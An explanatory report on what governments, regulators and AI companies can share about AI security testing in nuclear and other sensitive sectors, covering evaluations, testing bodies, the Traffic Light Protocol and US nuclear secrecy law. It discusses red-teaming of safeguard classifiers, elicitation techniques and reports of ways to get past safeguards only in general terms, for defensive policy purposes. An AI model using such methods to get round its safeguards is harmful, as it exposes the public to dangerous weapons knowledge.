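# International cooperation on AI security in nuclear and other sensitive sectors: what can be shared and what must stay protected

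## AI tests, sensitive sectors and the bodies that might cooperate

International cooperation on AI security means that governments, regulators and companies in different countries share what they know about the dangers of advanced AI systems and how to test for them. Sharing is hardest in sensitive sectors, where leaked information or a failed system could cause mass harm. Nuclear technology is the clearest example, and others are biology and the cyber security of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

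If a government builds a good test of whether AI models hold dangerous nuclear knowledge, an ally may ask for it. The ally has a fair claim, since its own citizens use the same models. But the questions together may outline what a weapons designer needs to know, and the answer key would be more dangerous to share. The government could instead send only the scores, explain how it built the test without sending any questions, or offer to run the test on the ally's behalf. Each option gives the ally less than it asked for, and secrecy law may rule out some of them.

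### What a test consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is an exam. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, an exam it had developed with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions, all about knowledge with both good and harmful uses. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The exam also measured whether models hold back, and Scale found that those that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

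Governments mostly want to know how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is called uplift. An exam measures uplift only indirectly, because a model can answer correctly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Methods for measuring uplift are unsettled, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses the testing centre, is taking comments on a draft guide until February 2027.

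Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions had to be ones no model had ever seen, because models learn widely distributed tests. This reason for secrecy is unrelated to weapons and applies even to harmless tests, which lose their value once their questions appear in training data. Each new holder of the questions makes that slightly more likely.

Other evaluations test the model in a simulated environment. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy, which imitates a fictional company's computer network and challenges a model to attack it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it too. The network had no human defenders and the institute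 ran the models without their usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about what a member of the public could do to a well-guarded target. But the institute believes the models can do more than it measured. Two models have already beaten a test that took five months of expert work. An ally would need to do similar work to build its own, which is a large part of why it might prefer to ask for the institute's.

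Red-teaming is less structured than an exam. Experts act as attackers and try to make a model fail in any way they can find, for instance by getting it to answer a question it should refuse. They produce a list of weaknesses, which stays dangerous until the developer has fixed them.

Red-teamers often target the safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that flags or blocks dangerous conversations with the main model. To build a classifier, a developer needs many examples of dangerous and harmless conversations. In most fields, the developer's own staff can write them, but the people who know best which conversations about nuclear weapons are dangerous tend to work for governments, under secrecy rules that limit what they can tell a company.

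Most people use AI by sending text over the internet to a company's computers, which send text back. The company can watch for abuse, fix a faulty safeguard overnight and cut off a user. But anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run and alter the model without the company, and no one can recall the copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Their models are called "open-weight" and the rest "closed". In tests of cyber skills, the UK institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At least in cyber security, then, an ability that a company can supervise today will probably be available without supervision within a year.

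An outside tester can run most evaluations through a connection to the model, without having its weights. When a company provides that connection before the public can use the model, the tester has pre-release access.

### AI inside a facility, and AI that could help attack one

The phrase "AI and nuclear security" covers two subjects that are easily confused but involve different experts and different secrets. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation, has published separately on each. Its *IoT Expert Report* (2026) deals with AI and networked sensors inside nuclear facilities. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) deals with the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whoever is using them.

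A nuclear plant operator might use AI to run the plant more efficiently or to detect intruders. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes adoption in nuclear plants as still at an early stage, limited to pilot projects and small deployments. Operators have good reason to share what they learn, because none has much experience of its own, the engineering problems are similar everywhere, and a serious accident can affect other countries. Some guidance is already shared publicly. SecurityWeek's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure OT* reports that government agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand jointly wrote and published a 25-page guide to using AI in operational technology,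 the computers that control physical machinery.

Secrecy starts with the details of individual plants, because a document that describes which system controls which pump, and how staff protect it, would help a saboteur. According to the IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*, a cyber-attack could cause physical damage or disable safety systems, give attackers access to secret information, or lead to the theft of nuclear material. Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's office for coordinating safety and security, told NDTV that hackers have already got into nuclear power plants. Adding AI gives attackers something new to tamper with, such as the data the system learns from.

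With general AI models, the worry is that someone who may never go near a plant will ask a chatbot for help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, gives the example of someone targeting a site that processes nuclear or radiological material. The case for sharing is that a company sells the same model in dozens of countries, so a weakness that a tester finds in London also exists in Tokyo. Sharing also helps because very few people understand both nuclear weapons and the testing of language models.

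The case for secrecy is stronger for AI tests than for plant guidance, because the test itself may contain dangerous knowledge. Test results can also be sensitive if a would-be attacker could use them to choose a model. In *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum warns of "information and attention hazards", meaning that a publication can give bad actors useful facts or simply give them the idea.

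The two subjects overlap. An attacker could use a general model to break into a plant's computers, and an operator could install a general model in its own offices. But confusing the two subjects leads to bad arguments. The IAEA openly publishes advice on AI in power plants, but this is no evidence that a government could publish a weapons-knowledge test. The secrecy around weapons is also a poor reason to withhold maintenance advice from a foreign operator.

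### The bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, is a research organisation inside the government with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. AISI describes its work as testing leading models before and after release and informing policymakers in Britain and in allied governments. In 2026 it moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that several other national institutes and independent testers, some of them in the US, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its pre-release access depends on the companies' goodwill and, as a US request about British testers showed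 in September 2026, on the US government's attitude.

The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) reports that the order kept the old legal definition, so the new name implies nothing about the technology. The centre's testing agreements, and most writing about it, use the name CAISI.

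Those agreements are the basis of its work. The centre announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models, and that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are useful because a refusal shows the tester that the safeguard works but not what the model knows, and safeguards can fail. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations involved such versions, or which subjects the evaluations covered.

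The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations and names cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not nuclear weapons. The centre coordinates evaluation methods with other agencies, including the Department of Energy, which holds US nuclear weapons expertise. An ally that wanted to test an AI model for nuclear risks would therefore probably have to work with other agencies as well as CAISI, whose own duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

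Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and that the two have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. The usual flow of secrets between the countries may not hold here, because the US has most of the leading companies and more knowledge of nuclear weapons, while Britain has the larger public testing staff.

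Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

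The members run some joint tests but mostly exchange methods. In 2026 they finished their first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice on how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable, get a model's best performance and decide what records to keep. Members can share this advice without revealing dangerous test questions. Canada's institute has argued that testers should be as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding sensitive details, such as their nuclear, biological and cyber datasets. Members also bring national interests to the network. NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would use the discussions to advocate for US interests.

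The IAEA is much older and much larger. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. WAM's *'World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy'* (2026) covers a speech in which its head, Rafael Grossi, stressed training, capacity building and technology transfer. The agency's AI work mainly concerns systems inside nuclear facilities, not testing chatbots for weapons knowledge. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* describes a research project it has started to find weaknesses in such systems and ways to protect them. In May 2026, it also held a week-long conference on nuclear computer security.

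National nuclear regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, decide whether an operator may run a plant and on what conditions. They would judge whether an AI system may go into a specific reactor, so they see the plant details that operators most want to protect. How they should write rules for AI and computer security is unsettled, and VCDNP (2026) organised a panel on the question at the IAEA's May conference.

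AI companies have their own channel for cooperation, the Frontier Model Forum. In its nuclear workstream, member firms work with outside specialists to develop shared threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), evaluations and countermeasures. The Forum releases material from this work only after domain experts have reviewed it. The firms matter to any exchange between governments because they hold the model weights, run the classifiers and see what users ask.

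### Who might receive the information

Whether it is wise to share something depends heavily on who gets it, and four groups of recipients need separate treatment.

Close allies are states that already share intelligence and defence secrets, such as the US, the UK and Australia. They have vetted staff, secure networks and a long record of keeping each other's secrets. The British and Australian institutes signed a memorandum in May 2026. They will share information on what frontier models can do, exchange research findings and may lend each other staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. DSIT is the British science department, which ran the UK institute at the time.

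A wider coalition, such as the ten-member network, brings in friendly governments without such deep ties. Its members include nuclear-armed states and countries with no power reactors, so some have much more to offer and to lose than others.

For Washington and its allies, the main rival is China, joined in nuclear matters by Russia. CAISI's duties include assessing the AI systems of "adversaries", and it has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The line between rivals and the coalition is not always sharp. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes how Beijing courts developing countries with open-source technology, and a government may well want good relations with both camps. The IAEA has members in both camps, including Russia and China, so anything it circulates to its whole membership also reaches rivals.

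The public is everyone else, including independent researchers, journalists, criminals, and plant operators in countries outside any of these arrangements. Published information also reaches rivals and enters the training data of future models, and no one can take it back.

Information can also move between the groups after it is first shared. An ally's institute may rely on contractors, its parliament may demand to see results, and its freedom-of-information law may require more disclosure than the sender's. A government deciding whether to give an ally its nuclear-related AI test therefore has to consider the ally's rules as well as its own.

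## The six kinds of information that can be shared

Governments, regulators and companies could exchange six kinds of information about AI in sensitive sectors: practice guidance, test methods, test content, test results, incident and vulnerability reports, and model access. For each, it matters what the recipient gains, how much harm a leak would do and whether the provider can take back what it shared. The kinds can overlap, since a single document on a new model might include the test methods, the scores and a question or two from the test.

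Practice guidance is advice on how to do something well, such as how to bring AI into a plant's maintenance department or how to staff a testing institute. It helps the recipient avoid other people's mistakes, and a leak does almost no harm as long as the advice leaves out the details of real facilities. The giver cannot withdraw the advice once it has spread, but will rarely want to. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts 14 types of information by the benefits and risks of sharing them with the international network of institutes. It classes lessons about running an institute, standards for managing risk and definitions of an "incident" as "no brainers".

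Test methods are the ways a tester builds, runs and scores an evaluation. Sharing them lets an ally make its own tests and lets two countries compare results, but it can't be undone. Most of these methods are harmless, and AISI already gives away its Inspect software. The exception is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers need it to avoid underestimating a model, but Thurnherr points out that the same techniques would help someone who wanted dangerous output. Thurnherr would therefore share evaluation standards by default and judge detailed methods case by case.

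Test content means the questions, tasks, answer keys and scoring guides. Sharing it saves the recipient months of expert work. In the nuclear and biological fields, though, a leak could directly reveal dangerous knowledge, which an institute cannot take back even if it writes new questions. Some nuclear test content may also be Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists.

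Test results are scores and the findings that accompany them. An ally can use them to see which models to worry about without testing every model itself. The harm from a leak depends on how detailed the results are and when they leak. Thurnherr puts results from before a model's release in the most restricted group, because a leak could help the developer's competitors and make companies less willing to cooperate. After the release, the same results move to the group that an institute should judge case by case. An institute can't take back a score it has shared, but most scores lose their value as new models replace old ones.

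An incident report describes something that went wrong, and a vulnerability report describes a weakness that someone could exploit. The recipient can use either to repair its own systems before an attack, so speed matters more than for any other kind of information. A leak does the most damage before the repair. The giver cannot take a report back, but repairing every affected system can make the report worthless to an attacker. Thurnherr would not give the network detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, since they could help someone steal a model, but thinks less detailed versions might be acceptable.

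Model access lets the recipient run its own tests instead of trusting someone else's scores. If a password leaks, a stranger could use the model, perhaps with its safeguards reduced, until the company notices and closes the connection. Supervised access is the only one of the six that the giver can take back, because the company can close the connection at any time, although the tester keeps whatever it has learned. The company cannot recall the weights once it has shared them, yet Thurnherr puts supervised access and access to the weights in the same, most restricted group, which seems too coarse.

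### Sorting the sensitive from the harmless

The six kinds are only a rough guide, since each contains both trivial and dangerous items. It also helps to ask how much an item adds to what is already public. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, officials deciding whether to classify new nuclear information must consider whether it is so widely known that classifying it would damage the credibility of the whole classification system. They also weigh the help it would give terrorists or hostile states against the benefit to the public. If they still have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must not classify it.

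How long an item stays sensitive also matters. The timing of a nuclear shipment is sensitive until the shipment arrives, while a weapon design stays dangerous for decades. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) required officials to set an expiry date for ordinary national security secrets, usually within 10 years and at most 25, but made an exception for "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction". In AI testing, a trick that gets past a filter may work for only a week, but a good test question about weapons physics will be as sensitive in 2040 as it is now.

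Finally, an item is more dangerous if it identifies a specific weakness. Knowing that many plants run old software helps an attacker much less than knowing which system at which plant needs an update. The person holding the information may not see the danger. The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), a draft guide, gives the example of configuration details that an operator considers nearly worthless but that show an attacker where a safety system is vulnerable. The guide also counts a flaw in a minor system as sensitive if it suggests that a more important system has the same flaw.

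### Information hazards

Sharing information that is already public can still do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the standard account of why, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a "data hazard". A general idea without the details can be an "idea hazard". For example, knowing that a fission bomb is possible helps a state that is capable of working out the rest. An "attention hazard" comes from pointing at something already known. A would-be attacker has many options and does not know which are best, so a well-informed defender who voices concern about one of them narrows the search.

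Test content is mainly a data hazard. Scores and filter lists are mostly attention hazards, which are harder to judge because the sender can truthfully say that everything in the message is public.

US nuclear rules in the eCFR bar people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming whether suspected secrets in the open literature are accurate or classified, because a comment could do more damage than the original publication. If weapons experts wrote the answer key for an AI test, it would confirm which published claims are true, even if every answer came from the open literature.

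Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to withhold information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them will infer that the information is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues the hazards but does not estimate how common or serious they are. A disclosure might do harm by drawing attention to a danger, but almost any discussion of the danger draws some attention to it, so an attention hazard alone cannot justify secrecy.

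### The compilation effect

Harmless items can become sensitive when gathered together. A full set of production records shows how much material a plant makes, even though a single record may reveal nothing. The eCFR rules cover both two unclassified facts that may reveal a secret when combined and a large collection that may deserve secrecy because of its "selection, arrangement, or completeness".

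Classification experts have disagreed for decades about whether to classify large collections of unclassified information. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) argues that such a collection should stay unclassified if the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary can gather the same items without spying, so classifying the collection costs money, protects nothing and makes people take real secrets less seriously. If the assembled items do reveal a secret, the paper argues, officials should have classified at least one of them.

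American courts have ruled both ways on whether the government can withhold unclassified information because it is sensitive when compiled. In 1976 one court ordered the Defense Department to release the unclassified titles in an index of its research reports, although the department argued that together they revealed the direction of its research. In 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold resource ratings for 168 combat units, even though an Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. Quist thought the judges had mostly deferred to the Army's reading of its own rules.

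Quist's argument works better for a mechanically compiled list than for an AI test. Quist accepted that an expert who selects or evaluates public facts adds something, and that officials might have to classify the addition. A test of dangerous knowledge depends on that kind of selection. Each question might come from an ordinary textbook, but the choice of questions shows which facts are important.

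AI also makes it easier to compile information. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, StJohn-Green's conference paper on the IAEA draft, warns that language models can gather scattered public data and infer a nuclear facility's layout or operations. Scattering facts across many documents therefore protects them less than it used to, and withholding a compilation also achieves less if anyone with a good model can make one.

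The practical difficulty for governments that share information with each other is keeping track of everything that has been disclosed. The IAEA draft recommends that an organisation send all requests for sensitive information through one office where possible, because separate units can give different answers and accidentally disclose something. The problem is worse across borders. An ally might receive scores from one institute, methods from another and an incident report from a company, and none of the senders would know what the three revealed together.

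### The Traffic Light Protocol

A sender who decides to share still has to tell the recipient how far the message may travel. Security teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government centre created in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyber incidents, now maintains it. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* sets out four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

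- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing inside the recipient's organisation with people who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER allows the same, and also sharing with the organisation's clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's wider community, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with anyone.

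Anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must ask the sender. The system is popular because an engineer can label an email in seconds without consulting a lawyer.

The main weakness of the labels is that they are not legally binding. FIRST describes the protocol as "not a formal classification scheme" and does not intend it to affect freedom-of-information laws. A recipient who ignores a label may lose the sender's trust and get no more messages. That risk is probably enough between teams that depend on each other every week, but it offers little protection for a nuclear test result in a foreign ministry's files. For sensitive nuclear information, the IAEA draft recommends an agreement between the states that sets out how the recipient will protect it and what happens if someone requests it under freedom-of-information law.

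A sender from outside cyber security can also misjudge who may receive a message under these definitions. The "clients" of a team with national responsibilities include its stakeholders and constituents, so a TLP:AMBER message to a national AI institute could reach many organisations. If the sender of a TLP:GREEN message does not define the "community", recipients should assume that it means people in cyber security and defence, which might leave out the nuclear regulator.

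### Three hard examples

Suppose a British tester tells a Japanese colleague only that a certain model failed a test of its nuclear safeguards. Japan can use this to keep the model out of sensitive offices, and the message contains no test questions or technical help for a weapons builder. But it does identify a weak model, so anyone who saw the message while looking for a cooperative one would know where to start. Thurnherr similarly warns that leaked results could steer malicious actors towards directions they would not have thought promising.

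The risk of publishing a failing score depends largely on whether the developer can fix the fault. The maker of a closed model may do so within days, after which the score no longer describes the model in use. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model will keep the weakness for as long as anyone uses them, though an attacker could also have found it without the score. If an institute publishes every pass but withholds the fails, readers will assume that a missing result is a fail, so the institute needs to decide what it will publish before it sees the results.

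Deciding whether to share a list of the topics that a filter screens for is harder. A foreign regulator could use the list to check that the filter covers the right dangers, and another developer could use it to build a filter. A list as general as a textbook's contents page is harmless. As the list gets more detailed, it starts to show what specialists consider most important, and a careful reader may notice what is missing. It also goes out of date slowly, because the physics does not change.

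US officials face a similar problem with classification guides, which list the topics that are secret. Under the eCFR rules, agencies are to limit even the unclassified guides to people who need to know. A cautious official would probably treat a detailed filter list the same way, but the companies that build the filters would also need to know.

The last example is a report that users can get past a safeguard. Saying only that this is possible adds little, since most specialists assume that every safeguard has holes. If the report includes the method, readers can use it to get past the safeguard until the developer fixes the hole. But the developer needs the method immediately, and other developers may need it too, because it might work on their models. StJohn-Green describes the nuclear equivalent, in which an operator fixes a flaw and treats the details as if they no longer mattered, while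 other plants still run the same equipment.

Each extra recipient can protect more users but also increases the risk that the method will leak. A reasonable compromise is to send the method to the developers who can act on it, warn allied institutes without revealing the method, and publish only after the repairs. TLP:AMBER+STRICT is a better label for the report than the more restrictive TLP:RED, which would stop the recipient from showing it to the engineers.

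### A starting table

The table gives a default for sharing each kind of information with each group of recipients. Anything public also reaches rivals, so a government cannot in practice give rivals less than it gives the public, except for model access. It may sometimes want to give rivals more, such as a private warning about a danger to everyone. These defaults are a starting point and still need to be checked against secrecy law, export controls and the record of actual exchanges.

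| Kind of information | Close allies | Wider coalition | Rivals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice guidance | Share | Share | Share, without plant details | Publish, without plant details |
| Test methods | Share, including elicitation where needed | Share most; elicitation case by case | General principles | General principles |
| Test content | Case by case | Withhold; offer to run the test | Withhold | Withhold if dangerous |
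| Test results | Share in detail | Summaries after release | Same as public | Summaries, after any urgent fix |
| Incident and vulnerability reports | Share quickly; method only if they can act on it | Warning first, details after the fix | Same as public, plus urgent warnings of shared danger | After the fix, without the method |
| Model access | Supervised, before release | After release | None before release | Released product only |

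## How secrecy law applies to AI tests

Secrecy law can override any of these defaults, and American law matters most because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States. The US has two separate systems for keeping information secret. Under one, the president could simply give Japan a classified test of cyber skills, but under the other, sharing a test that contained nuclear weapons secrets would require a kind of agreement that the two countries do not have.

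### Two ways for information to become secret

Most American secrets are ordinary information until an authorised official decides, under the 2009 executive order on national security information, that a leak would damage national security. The government must also own, produce or control the information. A company's independent discovery of a software flaw is therefore not secret, even if an intelligence agency already has a secret file on the same flaw.

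The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes some information secret by default. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this category as all information on three subjects: "the design, manufacture, or use of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when officials declassify or remove it. The definition makes no exception for information that comes from outside the government, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

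Read literally, the third subject would cover much of a power-plant engineer's work, but the government declassified most civil reactor knowledge decades ago. The secrets that remain mostly concern weapons and the production of material for them. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the rule that implements the Act, gives the department authority over Restricted Data across the government. Unlike many ordinary secrets, Restricted Data never becomes public automatically with age. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it cannot declassify a nuclear test question by itself, even if the question looks harmless to its staff.

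### When a model works out a secret by itself

Suppose a tester asks a model questions about weapons, and the model combines textbook physics and old public reports into a correct account of something the government keeps secret. The answer may be Restricted Data even though nobody has leaked anything.

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that secrecy law could well cover a model's output even when the model draws only on public facts. Their main precedent is the 1979 case *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland, a journalist, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government accepted that the science was public but argued that the article set out certain concepts together for the first time. The judge, with some reluctance, temporarily banned publication. A model that assembles public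 facts does something similar.

The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge seemed to infer the "reason to believe" from the danger of the material. That reasoning would put AI developers at greater legal risk, because several have publicly warned that their models might one day help with nuclear weapons.

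The case is a weak precedent, though, because it produced only a preliminary order from one trial court. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the Act can apply to information that private people work out for themselves.

A federal regulation also makes "born secret" less automatic than it sounds. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*, the Energy Department may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make that decision. They must make it in writing and cannot delegate it. The department must then announce the decision publicly, without details. Companies produce far too many test transcripts for a cabinet secretary to read, so an answer from a company's own test almost certainly has no official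 classification.

Circulating the answer is still risky. On the government's traditional reading, the statutory definition covers it, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the Act. The company may not know whether the answer is correct, since most of the people who could tell are under secrecy rules. Private output of this kind is probably not officially secret until the Secretary acts, but a company that publishes it takes a legal risk that is hard to estimate.

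The special procedure for private information is unlikely to apply if a weapons laboratory supplies the questions or a company runs the test under a government contract, and officials can then use their normal classification guides. The Department of Energy rule also requires a review of new documents that incorporate possibly classified information from the open literature. Even a government test built entirely from textbooks could therefore need a classification review before anyone sent it abroad.

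Zhang and Henderson also ask whether model weights can be Restricted Data. They suggest that an open-weight model might be "born secret" if the public can extract nuclear secrets from its weights. The developer of a closed model can filter its output, so perhaps only the output would be secret. If the government adopted this view of open weights, every download would be a potential disclosure of nuclear secrets. The government seems unlikely to do so for a model that millions of people already have, but a developer would want to know its view before releasing the weights. Zhang and Henderson want officials to publish clear thresholds and a process for asking, since small developers lack the private contacts that large ones have. They also ask whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct the secrets.

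### Who may read the test log

A test log contains the questions, the model's answers and usually the scores. If any of it is Restricted Data, a reader must have a security clearance and a need to know. The US normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, and most engineers at AI companies don't have one, so the people who could correct the model may be unable to read what it got wrong.

The marks can be more sensitive than the answers because, like an expert's answer key, they confirm which claims are true. One workaround is to tell the company only which broad kind of question caused trouble, without the text or the marks, though the company then has much less information to help it find the fault. Anthropic had a related problem when it built a nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. According to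 Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA had to keep some information classified, so the two organisations tested the classifier on synthetic prompts.

Testers can avoid some problems by deciding how the log will be handled before the test begins. If they expect dangerous answers, they can use cleared staff and secure computers, then ask a classification officer which parts of the log can be shared. This is slow and expensive. But if a secret turns up in a log on an ordinary company network, someone has to trace every copy, including backups and any copies that foreign colleagues have opened.

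### How a nuclear secret lawfully reaches an ally

The US government can give Restricted Data to another country only under an agreement that meets the Act's conditions. Section 123 requires the recipient to guarantee that it will not let the data reach unauthorised people or leave its control without American consent. The President must determine in writing that the cooperation will promote American defence without creating an unreasonable risk to it. Congress can then review the agreement.

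Section 144 limits what the partner can receive. For peaceful cooperation, this can include information on civilian reactors, the production of nuclear material, and health and safety, but not weapon design. An ally that contributes substantially to mutual defence can receive more, for purposes such as defence planning, training and judging what an enemy's nuclear forces can do. NATO receives some nuclear information in this way. Only a country that has made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons can exchange information to improve its own weapon designs.

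Congress added the provision on weapon design in 1958 with Britain in mind. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before and wanted to restore the nuclear partnership that the US had largely ended after the war. The two governments signed what is usually called the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. They extended it repeatedly and agreed in 2024 to remove its expiry date. It gives Britain far wider access to American weapons knowledge than other allies have.

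Even this agreement does not clearly cover AI tests. It serves military purposes, such as defence planning and improving British weapons, and testing whether a chatbot reveals secrets to the public is not obviously necessary for any of them. Such a test might count as part of assessing a threat, but lawyers in both countries would have to agree. The information would also normally go to the British defence ministry and its weapons scientists, and AISI's staff would need the right clearances to see it.

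The memorandum between AISI and CAISI cannot replace an agreement under the Act, and CAISI has no power to send Restricted Data abroad on its own. The Act assigns this work mainly to the Energy and Defense Departments, acting on the President's authority. Even the State Department needed special authority to communicate Restricted Data, and Counsel Stack's *Control of Information* includes a 1962 presidential order on the subject. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still secret despite its name. It mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and can go to an ally only under the same kind of agreement.

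Permission to share nuclear secrets has to be specific, even between close allies. Australia is among America's closest intelligence partners, and under the AUKUS submarine deal it can receive secrets about naval reactors. The deal does not cover weapon design, so Australia could not lawfully receive an AI test that contained weapon design secrets. Britain could not forward its own copy without American consent. It could build a separate test from its own weapons knowledge, but after nearly seventy years of exchange it might struggle to show that none of that knowledge came from the US.

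### Nuclear information that is protected but not classified

The law protects many details about nuclear plants even though they are unclassified. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls Safeguards Information, which includes the security plans of nuclear plants and details of their guards and alarms. People don't need a security clearance to read it, but they must have a background check and a need to know. The Energy Department has its own category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. It covers unclassified government information about certain nuclear facilities, their security and some aspects of weapons, if a leak could make sabotage, theft or illegal weapons production significantly more likely.

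These categories matter most for AI inside a plant. An operator testing an AI system for detecting intruders might use real camera positions and records of past alarms, which could make the test data Safeguards Information. If it did, the operator could not send the data to an AI company's ordinary servers or to a foreign operator with the same problem. It could share the test's design, and perhaps a version based on an invented plant.

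The British equivalent is sensitive nuclear information, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation requires the civil industry to protect. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 is broader. It makes it a crime to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it, whether or not an official has marked the information as sensitive. A red-teamer who published a transcript about breaking into a named British plant could therefore be breaking the law, even if a chatbot had written every word.

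No international body can order a country to share such information. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that nuclear security is entirely a national responsibility. The main treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, requires states to protect information they receive from each other in confidence, but not to hand over anything their own law keeps secret. Non-binding IAEA guidance recommends that each state decide which nuclear information is sensitive, label it and limit access to it, but national labels differ. An American plant's security plan, for example, does not automatically count as sensitive nuclear information in Britain. This is one reason for states to make the agreements that the IAEA's draft guide recommends.

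### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Outside the nuclear field, the US government has chosen to make its main standard for testing AI secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term further, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised this gap with Congress.

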